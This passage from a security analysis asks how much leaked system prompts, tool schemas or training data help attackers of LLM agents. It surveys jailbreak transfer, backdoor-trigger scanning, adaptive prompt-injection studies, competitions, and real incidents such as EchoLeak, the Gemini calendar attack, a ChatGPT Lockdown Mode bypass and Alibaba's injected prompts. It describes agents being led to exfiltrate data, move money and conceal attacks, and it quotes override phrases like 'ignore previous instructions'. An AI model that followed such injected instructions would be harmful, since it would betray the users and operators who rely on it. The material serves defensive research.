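None of these experiments isolates the value of a deployment's private data. To measure it, researchers could train two surrogates from the same public model, one on the leaked data and the other on the same amount of public data about the same task. They would then run the same search for attacks on each surrogate and compare how often the resulting attacks worked on the real system.

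Tan and colleagues came closest to testing whether training data helps an attacker, using a target they had fine-tuned on programming exercises. The PGP attack succeeded 72% of the time when one of the attacker's surrogate models had been trained on different programming exercises, and 76% of the time when none had been trained on programming data. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so there is no sign that knowing the task helped. However, an attacker with the actual examples would know more than the task, and PGP is designed to find weaknesses that don't depend on the task.

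Private data might be more useful for attacking rules that exist only in one deployment. The experiments with chat models all used requests that nearly every developer forbids, such as asking how to make weapons. A public model already has safeguards against these requests, but only a surrogate trained on the invented bank's own data could imitate how its agent applies the refund policy.

Tan and colleagues also propose a defence that depends on a different secret, a random key. Before fine-tuning, the operator uses the key to reorder the units inside the public model and rescale some of its weights. The changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers, but fine-tuning starts from different weights. In tests on targets built from four public models, this cut PGP's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. Reordering the units shouldn't change what a model learns, so the protection probably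 comes from the rescaling, which alters how strongly fine-tuning affects each part of the model.

Guessing the key at random helps an attacker little. After ten random guesses for each of three public models, the best attack on each succeeded 29.9% of the time on average. But the key doesn't stop an attacker from training a surrogate on the target's replies.

### Images that fool only one model

Attacks on models that accept images transfer much less well. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, researchers tested more than 40 models that process both images and text. They altered images to make a model comply with harmful requests, but found it very difficult to make an image that worked broadly on other models.

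Some image attacks partly transferred between models that had started with identical weights and differed only in how much further training they received or what data it used. Even then, no attacks transferred between models trained in one stage and models trained in two. One possible explanation is that an image can vary in far more ways than a short piece of text, so a search can exploit tiny details of how one model processes images that another model doesn't share.

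So an attacker who wanted to hide such a pattern in a letter uploaded to the bank would need a very close copy of the bank's model. It would be easier to write the injection in the letter in ordinary words.

### Finding triggers that someone has planted

An attacker can also use training data without a surrogate, by looking for a *backdoor* that someone else has planted. To plant one, a person who can alter the training data adds examples that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, but to behave normally otherwise. Someone reading leaked training data could search for an odd phrase that keeps appearing before strange answers.

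The data may not have to leak, because backdoored models tend to memorise the planted examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses this memorisation to find triggers. Like Barbero and colleagues' extraction from OLMo 2, it starts by giving the model chat markers and collecting the text that follows. It then tests suspicious phrases from that text for two signs of a trigger: the model's attention to the phrase is almost independent of the rest of the prompt, and the phrase makes the model's reply much more predictable. The scanner produces a ranked list of likely triggers.

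*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor trigger that always produced the same reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also recovered a working trigger from most of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, a harder case because the output varies.

Microsoft built the scanner for defenders, but an attacker could run the same procedure on any model whose weights are available. The attacker might not need the exact trigger, because Microsoft found that parts of a trigger often work, and in some models a single token is enough. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a three-token trigger has 10^15 possible combinations, but if any one of the three tokens works alone, the attacker has to test at most 100,000. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical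 Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated backdoors in versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. It asked for the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor. Someone who had the planted examples might spot the pattern quickly, so leaked data could be much more valuable here than access to the model.

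The scanner doesn't work on models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. An attacker might try to get round this by training a copy on the model's output and scanning the copy. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that a backdoor can pass from one model to another through distillation, but the researchers had designed those backdoors to survive it. Both models in their main set-up were also Llamas with the same vocabulary. An ordinary backdoor might not carry over to an attacker's copy.

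A working trigger could help an attacker more than any other leaked material, because the model has learned to respond to it. But it helps only if someone has already planted a backdoor in that model. An operator who finds a trigger in its data should remove the planted examples and retrain or replace the model, because whoever planted the backdoor could still use it even if the data stayed secret.

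### Topics and languages that safety training missed

A model developer's safety examples can't cover every harmful topic in every language, so an attacker with a copy could list the gaps and try those first. The attacker would usually need the developer's examples, not the operator's. The invented bank's transcripts, for example, would be little help in working out how the underlying model learned to refuse requests for weapons.

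The language attack in Tan and colleagues' tests translates a harmful request into a language that the safety training may have covered less well. It succeeded 17% of the time on average, with no knowledge of the target or its training data. On targets from Llama 2 13B, it succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 9% for GCG suffixes built on the public model.

However, a less common language doesn't always help the attacker. The jailbreaks that Wu and colleagues built from GPT-4V's system prompt worked much better in English than in Chinese or Thai. A model may also refuse requests on a topic missing from its safety examples, because it has learned a more general rule from those examples. An attacker who knows which topics are missing therefore still has to test whether the model will answer requests about them.

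Neither study tested whether an attacker who had read the safety data would find weaknesses faster than one who hadn't. The advantage is probably small for languages. Suppose a model handles 50 languages and its safeguards fail in 10 of them. An attacker who tries languages at random, without repeating any, would need 4.6 tries on average to find one, so a perfect list would save fewer than four tries. The list would save more if the safeguards failed in only one language, since the average would then be 25.5 tries. A list of weak topics could also save more, because there are far more topics than languages to try and the attacker usually cares about a particular one.

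## How far does an attacker get without any leak?

The value of a leak depends partly on how often attackers succeed without one. Several recent experiments tested attackers who didn't have the target's system prompt but could try repeatedly and learn from their failures.

### Adapting an injection to its target

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started mainly from injections that a browser agent had come across on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the wording of each injection and rewrote the page around it to remove private information. They then chose 1,024 tasks and attacked seven agents, each working in a sandbox with files, email, messaging and invented private data.

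In each task, the user asked for something ordinary and the agent read a page containing an injection. The first attempt used the injection unchanged. If it failed, a program reported which parts of the attacker's goal the agent had not carried out, one model analysed why, and another rewrote the injection. The rewriting model could change the injection's wording, format and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. Chen and colleagues reset the sandbox before every attempt and allowed up to 64 attempts per task.

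The last two columns split the adapted attacks by goal. Some goals only required the agent to say something in its answer, while others required it to change something in the sandbox, for example by sending a message or editing a file:

| Agent's model | Injection as found | Adapted injection | Adapted, changes something | Adapted, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
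| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

An operator who tested an agent only with injections copied from the web would badly underestimate the risk. But the overall rates also understate how well the two most resistant agents withstand the most damaging attacks, because about two thirds of the tasks had goals that involved only the agent's answer. Attacks that required the agent to change something, such as moving money at the invented bank, succeeded against Sonnet 5 less than 8% of the time.

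The attack succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks (27.73%), although the program searched separately for each agent. It succeeded against Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, on only 314 tasks, and on about nine in ten of those it also succeeded against the other six. On the 284 shared tasks, knowing a secret about any one deployment could have helped an attacker only a little.

Unlike a real outsider, the attacking models knew exactly what the user had asked for and received a detailed diagnosis after each failure. But the instructions Chen and colleagues published for these models don't include the agent's system prompt, so the results show how much an attacker can achieve through feedback alone. The results don't cover the newest models, some of which resist attacks better, as Gemini 4 Argon did in the agent-swarm study.

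### Experience from other systems

An attacker can also prepare by practising on other models. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built an attacking agent called PIMiner that keeps written notes on which strategies work, on what kinds of task, and when they fail. It practised on four OpenAI and Anthropic models and could see every step they took. In the final test, it had the user's task and ten tries, but all it saw from the target was the final output and whether the attack had succeeded.

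On 30 AgentDojo tasks, PIMiner succeeded 93.3% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86.7% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53.3% against GPT-5.1, none of which it had practised on. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded on only one of the 30 tasks. In a separate test with cheaper attacking models, notes from practice and from earlier tasks together raised the average success rate by 18% to 20%. These notes contained nothing private about the target. Practice cost about $20 in queries to the target models, plus a subscription for the attacking model.

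Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ECLIPSE*, also assume an attacker who doesn't know the system prompt, but they give the attacker more than ordinary access. The attacker is a user who wants the agent to do something its instructions forbid, such as collecting sensitive records and sending them out. The attacker first runs a copy of the agent in a sandbox to find a sequence of tool calls that would achieve the goal, then writes a natural-sounding request that leads the agent towards that sequence. The attacker also rewrites the tools' descriptions and, whenever the agent strays from the plan, adds corrections to the tools' results.

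ECLIPSE succeeded on 77.5% to 96.7% of 120 tasks across seven models without an external safety filter. With a filter, the rate was 69.2% on DeepSeek and 60.0% on Claude Sonnet 5. When the attacker sent only the written request, without using its control of the tools, success in the DeepSeek test fell from 69.2% to 27.5%, a drop of about 42 points. An ordinary bank customer doesn't control the tools. Even 27.5% may overstate such a customer's success, because the attacker used the tools' descriptions and schemas to plan the request.

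### When the defence is a secret

Some defences depend on the attacker not knowing how they work. One of these, MELON, runs an agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a hidden instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection, so MELON flags it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested MELON in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using an automated search with up to 800 queries per task. One model proposed injections, another scored the agent's responses, and the search built on the most promising attempts. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. When the researchers supplied the MELON paper and implementation details, the search produced injections that became inactive during a summary, and success rose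 to 95%.

Knowing about the defence therefore raised the attacker's success rate by 19 points. Without MELON, the same search succeeded every time on this model, so MELON cut the success rate by 24 points while it was secret and by only 5 once the attacker understood it. Most of its protection came from secrecy, but an attacker who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76% of the time. Nasr and colleagues say that results vary a lot from one run of the search to the next, so an uninformed attacker might close some of the gap by running it again.

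MELON was one of 12 published defences attacked in the study, most of which failed more than 90% of the time. In the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries before the first successful attack ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Those medians exclude tasks where the search never succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or that a defence might be in place. The competitors and the automated search both tried 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could attempt each combination. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

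### Public competitions

Most single attempts fail. In a 2025 competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. Around 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%, but every model broke each of the organisers' chosen rules at least once.

The paper also reports that most agents break nearly all the rules tested within 10 to 100 queries. Those queries came from a selection of attacks that had already succeeded in the competition, sometimes against the same model. Someone with a good collection of attacks can therefore succeed quickly, but a beginner writing new ones would probably need many more queries.

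*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with harder rules. The 464 participants usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing the attack in its final reply. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

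These participants had some of the knowledge that a leak might provide. They could read the conversation leading up to the injection, and they knew the exact tool call they had to cause, including its arguments. They did not have the full tool definitions. Even with this help, in 24 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results, nobody succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

Some successful attacks needed almost no knowledge of the target. In one, the attacker used a template to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation and show it a fake control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models. A general trick like this works about as well for an attacker who has never seen the target's system prompt as for one who has.

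A prepared attacker can also do much better than the average contestant. On 21 scenarios from the same contest, Wang and colleagues' PIMiner succeeded on its first try 28.6% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while human participants succeeded on 1.0% of their attempts. The human figure includes beginners and early guesses, so it understates what a skilled person could do.

### What a leak adds over many attempts

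Suppose a leak raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 2% to 8%. An attacker with one attempt is then four times as likely to succeed. With 50 independent attempts, the formula from the first section gives:

without the leak: 1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 = 64%

with the leak: 1 − (1 − 0.08)^50 = 98%

An attacker with the leak is now only about one and a half times as likely to succeed as one without it. After 200 attempts, even the attacker without the leak has a 98% chance of success.

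To have a 90% chance of at least one success, an attacker needs 114 attempts without the leak and 28 with it. The difference matters little to someone whose automated attempts cost a few cents each, but it could matter a great deal if the operator closes an account after ten suspicious messages.

Chen and colleagues trained a small model to screen pages for injections before they reached the agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. With this filter, the attacker's average number of attempts rose from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each task where the attack never succeeded as 64 attempts, and the final success rate fell from 93.55% to 84.18%. The filter also blocked 6.93% of harmless pages. Keeping a prompt secret doesn't block anyone's legitimate work, so it could be worthwhile even if attackers needed only a few more attempts.

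The calculation is different for an attacker who wants many victims rather than one success. If the attacker sends one injection to each of 1,000 customers and every agent reads it, a 2% success rate without the leak gives about 20 victims, and an 8% rate with it gives about 80. The leak quadruples the number of victims however many customers there are, while the chance of at least one success levels off as the number of customers grows.

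### Why attempts aren't independent

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. That assumption was far off in the tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, where the first attempt succeeded on 4.00% of tasks. If every later attempt had the same chance, the attacker would have succeeded on 28% of tasks within eight attempts, but it succeeded on 78.91%. The attacker was learning from its failures, so its later attempts were better than its first.

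Then progress slowed. After 64 attempts, the attacker had still not succeeded on 66 of the 1,024 tasks. If it had kept up the pace of the first eight attempts, it would almost certainly have succeeded on all of them by then. It had succeeded on the easy tasks early, and the ones that remained were much harder than average.

Success was similarly uneven in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, about 7 of the 37 scenarios would have had no successful attacks. The actual number was 24. Participants could choose which scenarios to attack, which may explain part of the difference.

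How much a leak helps therefore depends on which attempts it improves. If the attacker learns only what the first few failures would have shown, the leak saves a little time and barely changes the final result. A leak could help more than the formula suggests if it lets the attacker succeed at tasks where every other approach fails. Researchers could test this by running an adaptive attack until it stops making progress, then giving the attacker the system prompt and checking whether the attack succeeds on any of the remaining tasks.

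### When an attacker gets only one try

An attacker who can't see the result of an attempt has little to learn from. Nasr and colleagues point out that their search would become essentially random if it received only a yes or no after each attempt. A stranger who hides an injection in a letter to a bank's customer may not get even a clear yes or no. If the goal is to send money to the stranger's account, the stranger will see the money arrive if the attack works, but otherwise can't tell whether the agent resisted, a filter removed the text or the customer never uploaded the letter.

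Operators can also make it harder to keep trying after a failure by limiting messages, closing accounts and asking for proof of identity before opening new ones. The automated attackers in the experiments faced none of these measures and could fail dozens or hundreds of times. On a monitored product, those failures can reveal the attacker, as they did in Mu and colleagues' tests.

The victim may notice as well. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, its reply hid the attack well enough to pass the contest's checks only about 24% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A customer who reads that the agent made an unexpected transfer can call the bank, which may then block the sender. But users can't rely on such signs. In Chen and colleagues' test with the filter, the agent also completed the user's own request in 182 of the 194 successful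 attacks that changed something.

### Rehearsing on the same product

An attacker can avoid many of these limits by becoming a customer. Anyone who can open an account with the invented bank can upload letters to its agent, read the full replies and try to make it move money between their own accounts. The attacker can repeat this as often as the bank's monitoring and account limits allow. When an injection works, the attacker sends it to a victim, whose agent receives only that one attempt.

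Rehearsal is harder for an operator to detect when the agent runs on the attacker's own computer. An attacker can build a close copy of an open-source agent such as Codex CLI, which is partly why Wang and colleagues let PIMiner observe each step during practice. The company that hosts the model still receives the prompts, but it may not be able to tell an attack on a simulated victim from ordinary testing.

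A rehearsed attack can still fail against the real target, because models don't always respond to the same text in the same way. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The repeats used identical scenarios, and the success rate could be lower against a real victim, whose messages and data would differ from the attacker's. But if a rehearsed injection works even a quarter of the time, rehearsal has helped the attacker far more than a leak that raises a blind attempt's chance of success from 2% to 8%.

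Some agents are available only to a company's own staff. An attacker might reach such an agent by emailing an employee, but would have no account to practise on and might never see what the agent did. A leaked system prompt and tool schemas could be much more useful here, because the attacker could use them to build a copy and practise on that.

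## Have real attackers tailored manipulation to leaked material?

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave attackers private material and measured how much it helped. Showing that a real attacker has used such material is harder. A case counts as full proof only if the material had leaked, the attacker had it, and the attack used something from it that the attacker couldn't have got another way.

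Suppose the invented bank's tool schemas leak, and they contain an internal reason code for hospital refunds, HX-41. If someone then uploads a letter containing an injection that uses HX-41, and the code isn't otherwise public, the case meets the standard. A letter that only mentions a hospital stay doesn't meet it, because any customer might think of that. Leaked material includes a system prompt that an attacker extracts by questioning the agent, but not what a customer learns from ordinary use of the app.

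None of the real attacks described below, the latest of which dates from early December 2026, meets this standard.

### Injections sent blind

The cloud security company Wiz ran honeypots, which are decoy servers that look like real AI services, and recorded what attackers did to them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes injections against decoys running LangChain, Flowise, OpenWebUI and Node-RED, four programs for building or running AI applications. Wiz calls these attacks blind because the attackers didn't need to see the agent's reply.

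The attacker injected an instruction for the agent to run a command that looked up one of the attacker's internet addresses. Each address contained a different code, so the attacker could tell from a lookup which target had run the command. The attacker then sent further commands, which in the successful attacks installed a program that mines cryptocurrency.

This method requires very little knowledge of each target. The attackers only had to guess that some of the agents had a tool for running commands. A leaked tool schema would have shown which ones did, but the attackers could learn the same thing from the lookup after sending one message.

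Wiz didn't capture the wording of the injections but inferred it from the commands that ran on the decoys and from published attacks of the same type. Its reconstruction would fit any agent with a command tool, though the real messages could have contained details specific to each program. Either way, the case doesn't meet the standard, because the decoys belonged to Wiz and had no leaked prompts for an attacker to use. For the same reason, the study could not have recorded an attack tailored to a real company's leaked material.

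The attackers did use detailed knowledge once they had broken in. On decoys running LiteLLM, they read the master key from the program's memory, using the exact internal name under which LiteLLM stores it. Anyone can look up that name because LiteLLM is open source. The attackers also sent a message asking which model was behind the service. Wiz suggests that the answer helped them decide whether to steal the keys, run the model at the owner's expense or move on. Some attackers will evidently study a target's software when doing so is useful, and they can learn enough from public code.

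### Injections on public web pages

Several groups have searched for injections planted in web pages. In one survey, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches and adding results from two other sources, they had 15,387 injections. 54 templates accounted for 95% of these, and the most common was a command for the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

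Many of the people responsible were not attackers in the usual sense. Site operators had planted 78% of the injections on their own sites, and thousands of the injections were meant to stop AI systems from reusing content or to reveal that a visitor was a bot.

Very few of the injections named a product. About half were in HTTP headers, which are labels that servers send with a page and browsers don't display. Of those 7,887 injections, 38 (0.5%) were in headers named after ChatGPT or OpenAI, and these came from only a handful of sites. This count leaves out any products named in the injected text. In the whole collection, nine injections were attempts to get a system prompt and four were attempts to get other secrets, rather than to use private material.

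Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time, so a more recent leak can't explain most of these injections.

In April 2026, Google reported on its own scan of the same public archive. It found mainly pranks, requests about how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few injections tried to steal data, but they were crude. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. If attackers on the web are not using published methods, a lack of private information is probably not what limits them. This may be changing, since malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

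Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve more cases in March 2026, including instructions to delete a database, buy running shoes and send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of them as using a particular product's system prompt or tool names. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

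The most carefully targeted injection in Unit 42's report was on a page selling fake "military glasses". The page contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI system that reviews ads to approve it. One attempt tried to close the data record the reviewer might be reading and add a new entry marking the ad as approved.

The seller had evidently thought about how such a reviewer might work, but 24 different attempts look more like guesswork than inside knowledge. Someone who knew the reviewer's real format would probably have needed fewer. The seller may also have been trying to fool several reviewers at once. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a deployed ad reviewer.

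These surveys probably make real attacks look more generic than they are. Khodayari and colleagues, Google and the security company Forcepoint all searched for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". An attacker who knew a product well could leave those phrases out, and the search would miss the injection. Khodayari and colleagues also point out that a website can show an injection only to AI agents and an ordinary page to everyone else. None of the surveys covered private email, where an attacker targeting a particular company would be more likely to send an injection.

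### A string that stops Claude

Forcepoint's search found one injection that was clearly made for a particular developer's models. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections from live websites, one of which contained a long string of characters with Anthropic's name in it. The string lets developers test how their software handles a refusal. Frichette explains that Anthropic had documented it, and that an attacker who gets it into Claude's input can reliably stop the model from responding. Sewani mistook the string for a fake.

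*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a blog post written in the voice of a Claude-based agent, reports that someone targeted the agent by putting this string on its Wikipedia talk page. Each time the agent's software fetched the page, the session ended.

This was a real attack that depended on a detail of Anthropic's models, and the attacker put the string where one particular agent would read it. The attack could only stop the agent, not direct it to do anything, but it would still have counted as a full case if the string had been private and then leaked. Because the string was public, the attack does not meet the standard.

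The string also shows how much difference the right detail can make. When Khodayari and colleagues gave closed commercial models web pages containing injections, the models followed the injected instruction in only 5 of 800 runs. The comparison is indirect, because most of those injections were crude and the models were only summarising pages, but it suggests that an attacker who found a similar string in leaked material would have a strong reason to use it.

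### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers who attack real products often start by working out how those products behave. Their demonstrations show which internal details an attacker needs and whether the attacker would have to steal them.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant for Office that can read a user's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sends the victim an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the victim later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email together with the company's own documents. It then follows the instructions and puts private information into the web address of an image in its reply. When the victim's software tries to load the image, it sends the information to the attacker.

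To make this work, the researchers had to get past several obstacles:

| Obstacle | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| A classifier checked incoming text for injections | It missed instructions that read like a request to the human recipient |
| A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies | It missed links written in a less common format |
| The victim might not click on a link | Copilot's interface loaded images automatically |
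| A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites | One approved Microsoft Teams address would fetch content from other sites |

The last three findings were specific to Copilot, and the attack needed all three in order to work without a click. If the researchers had not known about the Teams address, for example, the victim's browser would have blocked the image and the information would have stayed inside the company.

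However, the researchers learned this by testing the product and analysing its list of approved sites, not from a leak. A browser must receive that list to enforce the rule. A criminal with a Copilot subscription could have done the same analysis and testing. All four findings concern the software around the model, and none of the steps that Reddy and Gujral describe relied on Copilot's system prompt. Microsoft fixed the problem in May 2025, before the details became public, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

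### Gemini and the calendar invitation

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, using instructions hidden in emails, shared documents and the titles of calendar invitations. When the user asked about the day's meetings, Gemini read the hidden instructions along with the real events. The attacks included deleting appointments, opening a smart window and starting a video stream from the victim's phone.

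They describe Gemini as a main model that plans a task and hands parts of it to specialised agents, each with its own tools. The tools differ between devices, and the Android app may have more than the web version. An attacker therefore has to know what the assistant can do on the victim's device, since an instruction to open an app won't work if Gemini has no tool for it there.

Only the step that opened the video call used internal knowledge. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reproduces the text of that attack, which named the internal function that opens a web address on an Android phone and imitated the format of one of Gemini's tool calls. The text also told the assistant to wait until the user typed an ordinary phrase, such as a thank-you.

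It is unclear whether that step needed the function's name. In the AgentDojo experiments described earlier, a template that named the agent's tools did no better overall than one that described the task in plain words. Nassi and colleagues present their results as evidence that attackers don't need extensive knowledge of a product or special access to it. They ran every experiment on their own accounts, so any customer could have studied Gemini the same way.

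*The Promptware Kill Chain* also classifies the video attack as having no reconnaissance stage. That classification seems to cover only what the injection did after reaching Gemini, because somebody must have learned the function's name beforehand. But nothing indicates that they learned it from a leak. After the researchers reported the attacks, Google added more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injections.

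### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

A more recent demonstration follows the same pattern as EchoLeak. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits the outgoing requests a prompt injection could use to steal data. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how the security company Check Point bypassed it.

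ChatGPT can preview a web page inside a conversation and runs the preview in a restricted area called a sandbox. Check Point found that ChatGPT blocked direct attempts to open a new window from the preview, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed new windows. The researchers could put another frame inside the preview and use an unblocked version of the window-opening function. The new window was outside the sandbox and could send chat messages to an attacker. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18.

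Here too, the crucial detail was about the software around the model. The preview runs in the user's own browser or desktop app, where anyone with enough skill can examine it, so an operator can't hide such a detail by protecting its system prompt.

Researchers often find weaknesses like these. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams demonstrated attacks on AI agents within ten days in July, including one on Claude for Chrome. Criminals with similar skills could presumably find some of the same weaknesses without a leak.

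### Incidents in the autumn of 2026

The autumn's reports of real attacks mostly concern theft. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool, sold on criminal forums, that runs on AI services paid for with other people's access keys. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

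The thieves Dragos caught with planted secrets come closer to tailoring manipulation to leaked material, because they had private prompts, but the credentials are the only part they are known to have used. Claude Code's source code has been public since March, but none of these reports connects an attack to it.

In the most unusual case, a large company tried to collect private material from other people's agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in early December a developer received error messages while using Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool through an AI agent. The messages included requests for the agent's model, task, instructions and allowed tools, as well as details such as the user's login name.

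Alibaba Cloud said that it sent the prompts to counter suspected automated abuse and that it would stop sending them. The developer gave the company none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The case shows a real attempt to get a system prompt and a list of tools by injection, but not an attack that used them.

It also shows how a web survey can miss a targeted injection. In the developer's tests, the message appeared only when a request carried the exact text that identified Alibaba's tool, and small changes to that text produced ordinary errors instead. A program that collects public web pages would therefore not have received the message. These tests came from one person's computer, though, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

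### How much does the lack of confirmed cases prove?

A tailored attack could easily go unnoticed. In a demonstration called ShadowLeak, an instruction hidden in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send data from the victim's inbox to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the victim's browser or in an employer's monitoring. An investigator would then need the AI provider's logs, which the provider may have deleted at the customer's request.

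A victim who finds the injection may still not recognise that it was tailored to leaked material. If a letter containing an injection tells a bank's AI agent to treat a refund as urgent, the attacker may have read in leaked material that urgent refunds skip a check, or may have guessed. Victims also have little to gain from publishing the details, which would embarrass them and help other attackers.

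A rough calculation shows what the lack of cases can rule out. Suppose victims notice 20% of successful tailored attacks, half of those victims have the relevant logs, 30% of those recognise the tailoring, and 20% of those publish the evidence. The chance that a given attack becomes a confirmed public case is:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.6%

If each attack independently has a 0.6% chance of becoming public, the chance that none of *N* attacks has become public is (1 − 0.006)^*N*, which is 55% for 100 attacks, 5% for 500 and 0.2% for 1,000. The 0.6% is invented, but if the true figure is similar, finding no public cases would be compatible with a hundred hidden attacks and hard to reconcile with a thousand.

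There are also good reasons to think such attacks really are rare. The attackers Wiz recorded could test thousands of agents without knowing anything about them. Thieves who obtain a prompt can often make money faster from a password in it than by manipulating the company's agent. An attacker targeting one product can often learn what they need by becoming a customer. The most likely exception is an attack on an internal agent that outsiders can't test, which companies would also have the most reason to keep quiet about.

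An operator could make these attacks much easier to recognise by planting a false detail. The bank could add a reason code to its tool schemas that no real transaction uses and nobody would guess, with a different code in each stored copy. If one of these codes turned up in an injection, the bank would know that the attacker had used leaked schemas and which copy they came from. This would extend Dragos's method from passwords and web addresses to details that only someone manipulating the agent would use.

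## Which secrets are worth keeping?

Security engineers argued about secrecy long before language models existed. Most of them start from a principle that the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. Two of his six requirements for a military cipher were that the enemy could steal the whole system without causing trouble, and that the cipher's users could change its key whenever they liked. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the same idea more bluntly as "The enemy knows the system", according to Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*.

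The principle is that only the key, a short value that users can replace, should need to stay secret. Modern encryption follows it. Anyone can look up how the RSA method scrambles a message, and the message stays safe as long as the recipient's private key does. Designers should build a system as if attackers already knew its design, but they don't have to publish it.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, accept that hiding how a well-built system works can make it harder to attack, because the attacker must first figure that out. But they object to relying on secrecy, because doing so gives the owner false confidence. They also argue that secrecy tends to weaken systems over time, since fewer people look for flaws.

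### When hiding helps the defender

Openness also helps attackers look for flaws. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, argued that under ideal conditions it helps both sides equally. The argument uses a standard model of software testing. After a long period of finding and fixing bugs, the chance that the next test makes the system fail is roughly:

chance of failure = *K* / *t*

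Here *t* is the time spent testing, and *K* is lower for better code. Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. An attacker without the code then finds flaws at 1/λ of the usual rate. But if the testers didn't have the code either, their *t* hours were worth only *t*/λ, and more flaws remain:

(1/λ) × *K* / (*t*/λ) = *K* / *t*

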